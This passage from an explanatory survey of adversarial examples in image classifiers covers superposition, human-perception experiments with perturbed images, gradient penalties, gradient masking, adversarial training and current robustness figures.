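A rival explanation of adversarial examples starts with how networks store features. Researchers often treat a hidden layer's activity as a point in space and each feature as a direction in that space. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps do little harm when few features are active at once, as is usual for ordinary inputs.

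A small example, based on vectors in the appendix of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, shows how an attacker can use the overlap. An input contains evidence for three classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has only two hidden units. It stores class 1 as (1, 0), class 2 as (0, 1) and class 3 as (0.71, −0.71), and computes each class's score by projecting the hidden activity onto that class's direction. With evidence e₁, e₂ and e₃, the first two scores are

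score 1 = e₁ + 0.71e₃,

score 2 = e₂ − 0.71e₃.

If the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 is 0.4, 0.5 and 0, the network gives classes 1 and 2 scores of 0.4 and 0.5 and correctly chooses class 2. If an attacker then raises the evidence for class 3 by 0.1, the three scores become 0.47, 0.43 and 0.03, and the network switches to class 1. The correct answer is still class 2, whose evidence is still 0.5. With a third hidden unit, the network could represent the classes separately and would not make this mistake.

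Evidence for class 3 is a real feature that the network needs to recognise class 3, but it does not help to choose between classes 1 and 2. The network is still sensitive to it in that choice, as a side effect of storing three things in two dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first connected this interference with adversarial examples. In its small networks, vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension.

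Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples are causally linked. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. To increase superposition, they made each feature active less often, which lets a network store more features with less interference on ordinary inputs. Vulnerability also rose, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. They then trained similar networks on adversarial examples, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about twice as much on average without adversarial training as with it.

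The evidence from real image networks is weaker, because nobody can directly change superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The more robust the network was, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activity. They read this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation. But a robust network may respond to fewer patterns in a photograph, which would make its activity easier to rebuild whether or not the stored features overlap.

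They also found that adversarial pictures activate more of these features. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 on ordinary photographs to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. Interference would produce such a rise, but so might any unfamiliar input. Random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

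Stevinson and colleagues gave their small networks a task like the three-class example, so they could always recalculate the correct label after an attack. When the hidden layer had as many units as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With two units, accuracy under attack was 98.7 per cent for two classes, 75.8 for four, 31.0 for six and 11.1 for eight. More classes also make the task harder, but widening the layer to five units helped much less when the number of classes grew in proportion. With 20 classes and five units, accuracy under attack was 33.5 per cent.

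Results from the same networks suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. When the input features were independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, 98 per cent of attacks transferred. Two networks can therefore share a weakness because they were trained on similar data, even if the attack adds nothing that predicts the new label.

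Another of their results is weaker than it seems. The changes found by a standard attack closely matched the theory's best change, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But in a linear network, that best change is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so an attack that follows the gradient was almost certain to find it.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of a vision transformer. They used the overlaps between the classes' weights to predict how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, such as "horse" when the attack turns a truck into a car. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the inserted layer had two units but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-unit network also classified poorly, with 58.7 per cent accuracy compared with 89.3. Some agreement is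 bound to occur in two dimensions because there are few ways to move from one class to another.

Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern without a narrow layer. As they increased weight decay, the number of dimensions used by the last layer's activity fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can therefore shrink leftover weights while making features overlap more. But this correlation describes the side effects of an attack, not how easily the attack succeeds. The low values for the wider networks suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer explains little about attacks on them. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but it is much harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

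The experiment with wrongly labelled pictures tests this account well, because a new network trained on the results of an attack based purely on interference should learn very little about ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they do not test this explanation. The three-class example shows how it could work. The most efficient small change from class 2 to class 1 raises the evidence for class 1 by one unit, lowers the evidence for class 2 by one unit and raises the evidence for class 3 by 1.4 units. A new network trained on such inputs, labelled "class 1", would learn something true from the first two effects and something false from the third. The 63.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 means that the true signal in those pictures was substantial, so interference can't have been all that the attack exploited.

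## Experiments on what people see in adversarial images

In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a network learned to recognise dogs from image changes that people would ignore. People might ignore them because the eye can't detect them, or because they matter very little compared with everything else in the picture. If the second explanation is right, people should respond slightly to the changes once an experiment weakens or removes the other evidence.

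### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, limited the evidence people could get from each picture by showing it so briefly that they made mistakes even on unaltered ones. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. The 38 participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between "cat" and "dog", "spider" and "snake", or "broccoli" and "cabbage", depending on the session.

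The researchers wanted to find changes that might also affect people, so they attacked ten networks at once and added a layer to the networks that blurs a picture away from its centre, as the eye does. They kept only the altered pictures that fooled all ten. Each pixel value changed by up to 32 of the 255 levels. This change is visible, but people with unlimited time generally still saw the original animal or vegetable.

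Any visible disturbance can make a picture harder to read, so in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, as a control. On two networks that they had left out of the attack, the upright perturbations succeeded 57 to 87 per cent of the time on one and 74 to 89 per cent on the other, while the flipped ones changed at most 1.5 per cent of answers. People also made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval).

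Part of this difference may arise because an upright perturbation covers the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one falls elsewhere. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5 per cent of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9 per cent of the controls.

Another condition in the original experiment gives better evidence, because neither available answer was right. Participants sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". People chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. Covering up parts of an aeroplane would not make people favour "dog", so the perturbations contained something that people, too, associate with the target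 class. But these changes were even larger, at 40 levels, so the result is weak evidence about patterns that are hard to see.

### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 levels. Participants saw two altered copies of one picture side by side and chose the copy that looked more like a given target, such as a cat or a bottle.

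This design can reveal very weak influences. Suppose a picture of an omelette gives a person 10 units of evidence for "omelette" and 1 for "cat", and a perturbation adds 0.1 for "cat". A person asked to name the picture will always say "omelette". But when the person compares two copies, the evidence common to both cancels out, and the extra 0.1 can affect which one they choose.

The researchers ran three versions of the test with nearly 400 people each. The table shows the percentage of choices that went in the direction the networks predicted, averaged over all sizes of change; guessing would give 50%.

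| First copy | Second copy | Choices matching the networks (%, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered towards the picture's own class | Altered away from that class | 53–55 |
| Altered towards a different class | The same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 55–57 |
| Altered towards a different class | Altered towards a third class | 55–57 |

Each version addresses a weakness in the others. In the first, people might prefer the sharper copy. In the second, they might choose the more distorted one, although a separate check suggested that they did not. The third version rules out both explanations. The researchers asked two questions about the same pair, such as which copy looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck, and the answers changed with the question. Its weakness is that people may interpret a strange question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat,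 in different ways.

Even a change of 2 levels had a reliable effect. In the third version, people's choices matched the perturbation 52 per cent of the time, while those of a network not used to make the perturbations matched it 85.3 per cent of the time.

A result of 52 per cent can be statistically reliable even when the effect is tiny. Each person judged 96 pairs, not counting a few obvious ones that tested attention. If the researchers divided these equally among the four sizes of change, each participant saw 24 pairs at the smallest size and made about 12.5 choices in the predicted direction instead of 12. Nobody could notice that difference in their own answers, and it shows up only across some 9,300 choices. The result could mean that people were slightly more likely to choose the predicted copy every time, or that the perturbation determined 4 per cent of choices and the rest were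 coin flips.

A classifier's confident error on a single altered picture is a different kind of result, because the perturbation has overcome the whole margin and switched the label. People who labelled single pictures made relatively few errors, even when the changes reached 16 levels. They have some sensitivity to these patterns, but their margin is far larger than the effect. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can perceive such patterns, but it does not show that people rely on them to recognise anything. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still summarises research of this kind as showing that people and models diverge systematically, with or without a time limit.

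The perturbations were also unusual. The researchers optimised them against six networks at once and made them work even when the image was rotated, shifted or resized, which probably favours patterns that many classifiers share. A perturbation made for one network might affect people less.

Some of the perturbations' influence on people seems to come from edges. In another experiment, people compared perturbations made with vision transformers and with convolutional networks, and chose the transformer version 60 to 63 per cent of the time. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, which tended to follow the contours of the original picture. But the difference in edges predicted people's choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.16.

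### Noticing a change and being influenced by it

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used changes of 5 levels in a brain-imaging study, after a pilot test placed changes of that size below people's threshold for detecting noise. In the paired test, changes of only 2 levels biased people's choices. The results are compatible because a detection threshold usually marks the point where people start to notice something reliably, and smaller changes may still affect them. The results suggest that people can be influenced by changes they would not report seeing, but an experiment would have to measure both effects with the same people and pictures to establish this.

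How visible a change is also depends on more than its L-infinity budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) asked people to tell 25 altered pictures from 25 clean ones. Participants flagged 42 per cent of the altered pictures when the limit was 16 levels, and 27.4 per cent when it was 8. These rates are hard to interpret alone, because a more suspicious participant flags more pictures of both kinds. In a second test, ten people looked at 40 pictures from four attacks, all with a limit of 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84 per cent of the pictures from one attack and about 30 per cent of those from the two least visible attacks.

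Small changes to a picture sometimes alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks kept within a common limit of 8/255 on a classifier that combines several resolutions of each picture. People overwhelmingly classified one altered picture of a house as a road, as the model did, and consistently saw a mountain in an altered picture of the sea. These are selected examples, but they challenge the usual assumption that changes of this size never affect the class a person perceives. If people also see a road, the model may not have made a mistake.

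### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to a strange picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. These are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they were not made by slightly changing a recognisable picture. Experiments with fooling images test whether people can find any resemblance between a pattern and its label.

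Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 patterns and gave them two labels to choose from for each. People picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. When they had to choose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of participants picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone took this as a sign of general agreement between people and machines.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this method counts the people who agree with the network rather than the answers that match. A person guessing at random among 48 labels will match the network on one of 48 pictures on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those with exactly one. By this standard, 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. In the two experiments with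 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on half the pictures or more. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data using the average share of matching answers instead.

| Pictures and options | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
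| Patterns like television static, 8 to choose from | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Digits with some pixels altered, 9 other digits | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 73.5 | 50 |
| Rendered 3D objects with altered texture, two labels | 59.6 | 50 |

The digit images, made with Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack, are the most relevant to individual pixels. Participants had to guess the machine's label for each image and could not choose the original digit. They agreed with the machine only 5 points more often than chance, so the altered pixels only faintly resembled the wrong digit, even though the same algorithm had drawn some recognisable digits on a black background. Agreement was much higher for images with an altered corner, which covered about 2 per cent of the pixels, but these corners sometimes looked like miniature versions of the target object.

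Dujmović and colleagues then showed that people's agreement with the network depends strongly on which labels they are offered. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. When the wrong labels shared visible features with the pattern, this fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could evidently use colour and outline to rule out unsuitable labels, but not to pick out the network's choice.

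The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make agreement harder. Those labels were also available to the network, but it still gave its own label more than 99 per cent confidence.

The choice of images mattered just as much. For the same ten classes, agreement fell below chance when the researchers used the images that other people had rated least like the class. People also did no better than chance on any of the noise-like images the researchers made to fool two networks. Images that fooled at least nine of ten networks were no easier for people when the competing labels were plausible.

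Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could see a gibbon in the well-known picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". They suggested that this might be due to the limits of eyes and screens rather than how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, which people can easily see. These failures show that networks can depend on things people see but disregard, though they don't settle why the tiny changes to the panda picture have no obvious effect on people.

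Part of the disagreement is about what a label means. Zhou and Firestone note that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick the best label from its list. A person who correctly guesses the classifier's label therefore shows that some resemblance is visible, but doesn't show that they would make the same mistake.

### Shapes in averaged perturbations

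A single perturbation usually looks like noise when magnified. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the noise hides a recognisable shape. They used 200 ImageNet photographs and 270 networks, making ten copies of each photograph for each network and adding slight random noise to each copy. They then attacked every copy and averaged the 2,700 resulting perturbations for each photograph.

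Averaging helps if the networks' perturbations share a pattern but otherwise differ. Suppose each perturbation combines a shared pattern with a random one that is ten times as strong and different for each network. Averaging over 270 networks shrinks the random part by a factor of about 16 and leaves the shared part unchanged, so the shared pattern ends up about 1.6 times as strong as the remaining noise.

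Participants saw only the averaged perturbations and chose from 20 classes. They named the class of the original photograph 80.7 per cent of the time on average, excluding the best and worst scores in each group. Guessing would give 5 per cent. The researchers did not test people on single-network perturbations. They instead tested a network, VGG16, which correctly classified 5.5 per cent of those and 56 per cent of the averaged ones.

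People recognised the original object in these perturbations, not the wrong class. The attacks were not aimed at any particular wrong label, and they worked partly by reducing the contrast of the object's own features. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers reversed the sign of each perturbation and rescaled it for display, which turned the negative of a frog back into a frog. The high recognition rate therefore shows that attacks weaken visible evidence of the original object, not that people can see a hidden dog in an altered picture of a cat. Recognising an amplified shape is also much easier than noticing it at its original strength.

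Attacks aimed at a particular class gave subtler results. In one example, an image of a hen was altered to look like a "cock" to the networks, and the hen gained a larger, redder crest. Menn and colleagues chose similar classes because dissimilar ones can be turned into each other in many ways (a car into a snake, for example), and the changes made by different networks would cancel out.

The averaged perturbations were also effective attacks. With every value changed by about 5 levels, they reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8 to 13.2 per cent, while perturbations from a single network reduced it to 63.3 per cent. Accuracy was 32 to 37 per cent when the averaged perturbations were restricted to the object, and 61 to 69 per cent when they were restricted to the background, although the background was larger. This fits the idea that the recognisable shapes cause much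 of the drop in accuracy, but changes to the object might reduce accuracy more than changes to the background whatever they looked like.

When the researchers averaged attacks over many networks, even one-pixel attacks produced outlines of the object. So a pixel that looks arbitrary in one attack can be part of a pattern that people recognise.

Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features also partly explain why a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures. Their test with people gives this little support because it covered only attacks without a target class. Ilyas and colleagues also altered their pictures using a single network, whereas averaging across networks removes whatever is peculiar to one of them, including any predictive patterns that the others did not learn.

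## Experiments that reduce a model's sensitivity

If classifiers are easy to fool because they respond strongly to small pixel changes, a network trained to respond less to those changes should be harder to fool. Researchers have tested this by penalising large input gradients during training and by training on adversarial examples. Both methods make networks more robust, but they also change what a network learns, which makes it hard to tell why they work.

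### Penalising the gradient

Gradient penalties are older than the name "adversarial example". Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, and again in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), wanted networks to do better on new data. They reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output, and added a term to the training objective that grows with the network's derivatives. For a modern classifier with training loss J, the objective becomes

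J(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₂²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To shrink the input gradient by adjusting the weights, training has to differentiate it a second time, hence the name "double backpropagation".

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this penalty as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers and pictures of printed letters, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The penalised networks were better than undefended ones at resisting attacks made for other networks, and they generally beat adversarially trained networks too when the attacks changed pixels by large amounts. Attacks made for the penalised networks still fooled them and all the other networks. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch,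 while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

People were also more likely to see the attacker's label in digits altered to fool a penalised network. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people digits altered by Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack, without revealing the original digits, and asked which label was most plausible. They chose the attacker's label for 16.4 per cent of the digits made to fool a penalised network, compared with 2.0 per cent of those made to fool an ordinary one. The study was small, though, and did not include an adversarially trained network.

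### When the gradient shrinks but the model stays breakable

A small measured gradient does not guarantee a robust model. Suppose a two-class network classifies a picture correctly with a margin of 3 between its logits. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin then has a size of 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. Multiplying all the logits by 50 leaves every label the same, so the same changes to the picture still flip its label. But the margin is now 150, and the slope with respect to the original margin falls below 10⁻⁶³. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the fast gradient sign method computes a gradient of zero and leaves the picture unaltered.

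Defensive distillation is a defence that led to gradient masking. It trains a network with its logits divided by a number such as 50, then removes the division when the network is in use. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that fast gradient sign attacks on their distilled networks for digits and letters usually changed nothing. But images altered to fool another network also fooled the distilled ones.

Masking was common in early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which a defence can hide its gradient:

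- It can include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values.
- It can change the picture or the network at random, so that the gradient differs on every run.
- It can pass the picture through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

An attacker can get around a defense that uses rounding by substituting a smooth function for the rounding step when computing the gradient, and can get around a randomized defense by averaging the gradient over many runs.

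One strong sign of masking, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that black-box attacks, made without access to the network's internals, succeed where white-box attacks, made with full access, fail. An attacker who knows more should not do worse. Other signs are that many small steps work no better than a single large one, that random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, and that accuracy stays above zero however large the perturbation is allowed to be. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of this screening and includes a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass the usual list of five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from masking.

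A gradient penalty could encourage gradient masking, since scaling up the logits of correctly labelled pictures also shrinks the gradient of the loss. Evidence that such a penalty makes a model more robust therefore has to come from strong attacks, including some that don't use the gradient.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Earlier gradient penalties had not come close to adversarial training on large collections of photographs. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, largely closed the gap on ImageNet with the objective

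0.8 J(x, y) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₁,

where ε is 4/255, the largest change the attacker may make to any value, and σ is 0.225, a constant that corrects for the scaling of the pixel values. They applied it to a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, and never showed the network an altered picture designed to fool it. The table compares it with ordinary training and with adversarial training that takes three attack steps per picture. Accuracies are in per cent, under AutoAttack where there is an attack, and the last column gives the training time per batch on eight processors.

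| Training | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty gave 92 per cent of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63 per cent of the computation. The gap in accuracy almost disappears at smaller budgets, as one would expect, because the penalty is based on a linear approximation that is more accurate for small perturbations. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result, because AutoAttack includes attacks that do not use gradients, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the researchers raised the budget.

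In the same study, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that earlier penalties failed because the networks used ReLUs. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the network's gradient also jumps, and training cannot reliably reduce a quantity that changes in jumps. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which have a similar shape but bend smoothly. With the gradient penalty, this raised accuracy under attack from 6.8 to 30.0 per cent and accuracy without an attack from 16.9 to 60.3 per cent. With adversarial training, the two versions had almost equal accuracy under attack, at 31.6 and 32.6 per cent.

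Their measurements of existing networks also suggest masking in an ordinary ResNet-50 that nobody had tried to defend. A ten-step attack failed on 0.25 per cent of pictures. On those pictures the L1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack succeeded on every picture, so the simpler attack had probably failed because the gradients were tiny.

### Adversarial training and its first-order effect

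In adversarial training, each update of the weights follows a search for the most damaging change to the current pictures:

minimise over the weights: the average of max J(x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

The inner maximum has no exact formula for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with K small steps along the sign of the gradient, each followed by a correction that keeps δ within the budget. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, estimate that training this way takes roughly K times as much computation. They consider this the main remaining obstacle, because the defence has repeatedly withstood attacks tailored to it.

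For a small change, the loss is about J(x, y) + g · δ, where g is its input gradient. By the dual-norm rule, the largest value of g · δ within the budget is ε‖g‖₁. Adversarial training therefore comes close to minimising the average of

J(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₁,

which is the objective of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues with slightly different constants. Finlay and Oberman use the dual norm in the same way in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), except that they square it.

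*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) shows that, for a linear classifier with weights w, training on the worst L-infinity changes is exactly the same as subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin before computing the loss. In the earlier example with the score x₁ + 100x₂, the L1 norm of the weights is 101, so a budget ε of 0.02 subtracts 2.02 from margins of about 1, and every picture counts as wrong. If training reduces the weight on x₂ to zero, the subtraction shrinks to 0.02. The classifier becomes robust and loses no accuracy, since x₂ never affected a label.

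In the other two-input classifier, x₁ + 40x₂, x₂ did help to predict the label. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can move x₂ past its average for either class, so the best weight for it is again zero. Adversarial training therefore removes x₂ in both cases, whether or not the original classifier relied on it. Here, removing x₂ raises accuracy under attack from about 9 to 79 per cent but lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs from 98.7 to 84 per cent.

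Johnson and Rim looked for a way to find the sensitive directions with less computation. Their method computes a small set of them from a ReLU network's weights and its pattern of active units, without any input gradient. On MNIST, attacks succeeded 28.0 per cent of the time. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along these directions lowered the success rate to 9.2 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.4 per cent. Training a network to respond less along the chosen directions took about an eighth as much computation as 40-step adversarial training. It matched that method's robustness for perturbations of up to 1.2 per cent of the picture's length, but was less robust to larger ones.

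### Why robust models have clearer saliency maps

The saliency maps of ordinary networks often look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks tend to be sparse, with most pixels near zero and the rest tracing the object. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) derive this sparsity from the L1 penalty in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

An L1 penalty favours sparse weights even when several pixels are useful. Suppose one pixel differs by 1 between two classes and another by 0.8, and a linear classifier's scores for the two classes must differ by 1. Using only the first pixel takes a weight of 1, and any mixture of the two has a larger L1 norm, so the penalty puts all the weight on the first. An L2 penalty would use both pixels, with weights of about 0.61 and 0.49.

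Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for two-layer ReLU networks. As the network and its training set grow while the attack budget and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, training approaches a classifier that makes as few errors as the data allow. Among all such classifiers, it is one that minimises

(average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁) + α × (complexity of f),

where f is the network's output, α is the ratio of weight decay to attack budget, and the complexity is a measure based on the size of the weights. So when several classifiers are equally accurate, this training favours one with sparse gradients.

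In experiments on larger networks, an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the L1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser, even at budgets too small to affect accuracy much. One measure of sparsity, the number of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, would rise even if every entry shrank by the same factor. The other, Hoyer sparsity, doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, so it is better evidence, and it also rose with the budget. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training with an L2 budget raised Hoyer sparsity, which supports the L1 explanation. The theorem covers only shallow networks and a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit as the budget approaches zero.

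Sparse maps need not look like the picture. Christian Etmann and colleagues offered a reason for the resemblance in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019). For a linear classifier with the score w · x, the distance from a picture to the boundary is

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cosine of the angle between w and x|.

In a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w. If training moves the decision boundary farther from an image vector of fixed length, the gradient must align more closely with that vector. Etmann and colleagues found the same relationship in neural networks, but it is weaker because the networks are not linear.

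This can explain only part of the effect. A typical CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 28. If its distance to the boundary rises tenfold, from 0.17 to 1.7, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the picture rises from 0.006 to 0.06, so the two are still almost at right angles.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared saliency maps with the edges in each picture. The correlation (on logarithmic scales) was −0.45 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and +0.56 for both the penalised and adversarially trained versions. They then trained a network to align its gradients with edges, without penalising large gradients. It classified 35.0 per cent of pictures correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 56.1 per cent for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Edge-like gradients therefore seem to contribute to robustness as well as result from it. But training for alignment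 may also have shrunk the gradients, in which case their smaller size would explain some of the robustness.

### How robust current models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 RobustBench models, published up to 2024, with networks trained without adversarial examples. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.3 per cent when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The attacker can therefore fool it on about a fifth of the pictures it otherwise labels correctly. *Auto-ART* lists a fast training method from 2020 at 43.2 per cent under attack and a model from 2023 at 70.7 per cent.

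The table gives Bunzel's averages in per cent. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures, in percentage points, from the published figure for the same architecture with ordinary training, where one exists.

| Pictures and budget | No attack | Under attack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
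| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The losses in accuracy are approximate because the ordinary networks came from other projects with their own training methods. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5 per cent accuracy, almost 6 percentage points above the most robust model.

Smaller networks do much worse under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for another 2026 defence on a mid-sized network, which labels 86.4 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 48 to 60 per cent under various attacks. Robustness also falls quickly as the allowed perturbation grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an adversarially trained 18-layer network's accuracy on attacked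 CIFAR-10 pictures is 47.0 per cent at 8/255, 22.3 per cent at 16/255 and 11.5 per cent at 32/255.

### Robust to small changes, weak to a few large ones

The L1 penalty can protect a model against small changes to all pixels, but by concentrating the gradient on fewer pixels, it can also leave the model more exposed to large changes in a few of them. Of the two earlier linear classifiers with the same total weight, the one with all its weight on ten pixels was far more exposed to one-pixel changes.

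Galloway and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell threes from sevens. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, at a perturbation size of 0.25, raised accuracy under that attack from 1 per cent for an ordinary classifier to about 71 per cent. They then tried a different attack, changing the pixels with the most extreme weights to white. Changing about 20 pixels reduced the adversarially trained classifier to guessing, while the ordinary classifier withstood the attack. A classifier trained with L2 weight decay held up reasonably well against both attacks.

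The results for deep networks are more mixed. When Galloway and colleagues randomly swapped 26 per cent of the colour values in CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary large network labelled 15.4 per cent correctly and an adversarially trained one 31.7 per cent. Adversarial training helped even though its perturbation budget did not cover such changes. A much smaller network, trained with both adversarial examples and weight decay, reached 63.1 per cent. But random swaps are a weak attack. Papernot and colleagues' attack, limited to altering 1 per cent of the values in each of 100 pictures, had nearly equal success rates against the two adversarially trained networks, at 28.4 per cent for the large one and 26.9 per cent for the small one.

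### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label, which is false if the budget is large enough. If each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by 0.5, an attacker can turn every image of a digit into the same uniform grey square, so no classifier can be robust on more than one class. When Galloway and colleagues tried this budget on threes and sevens, training failed.

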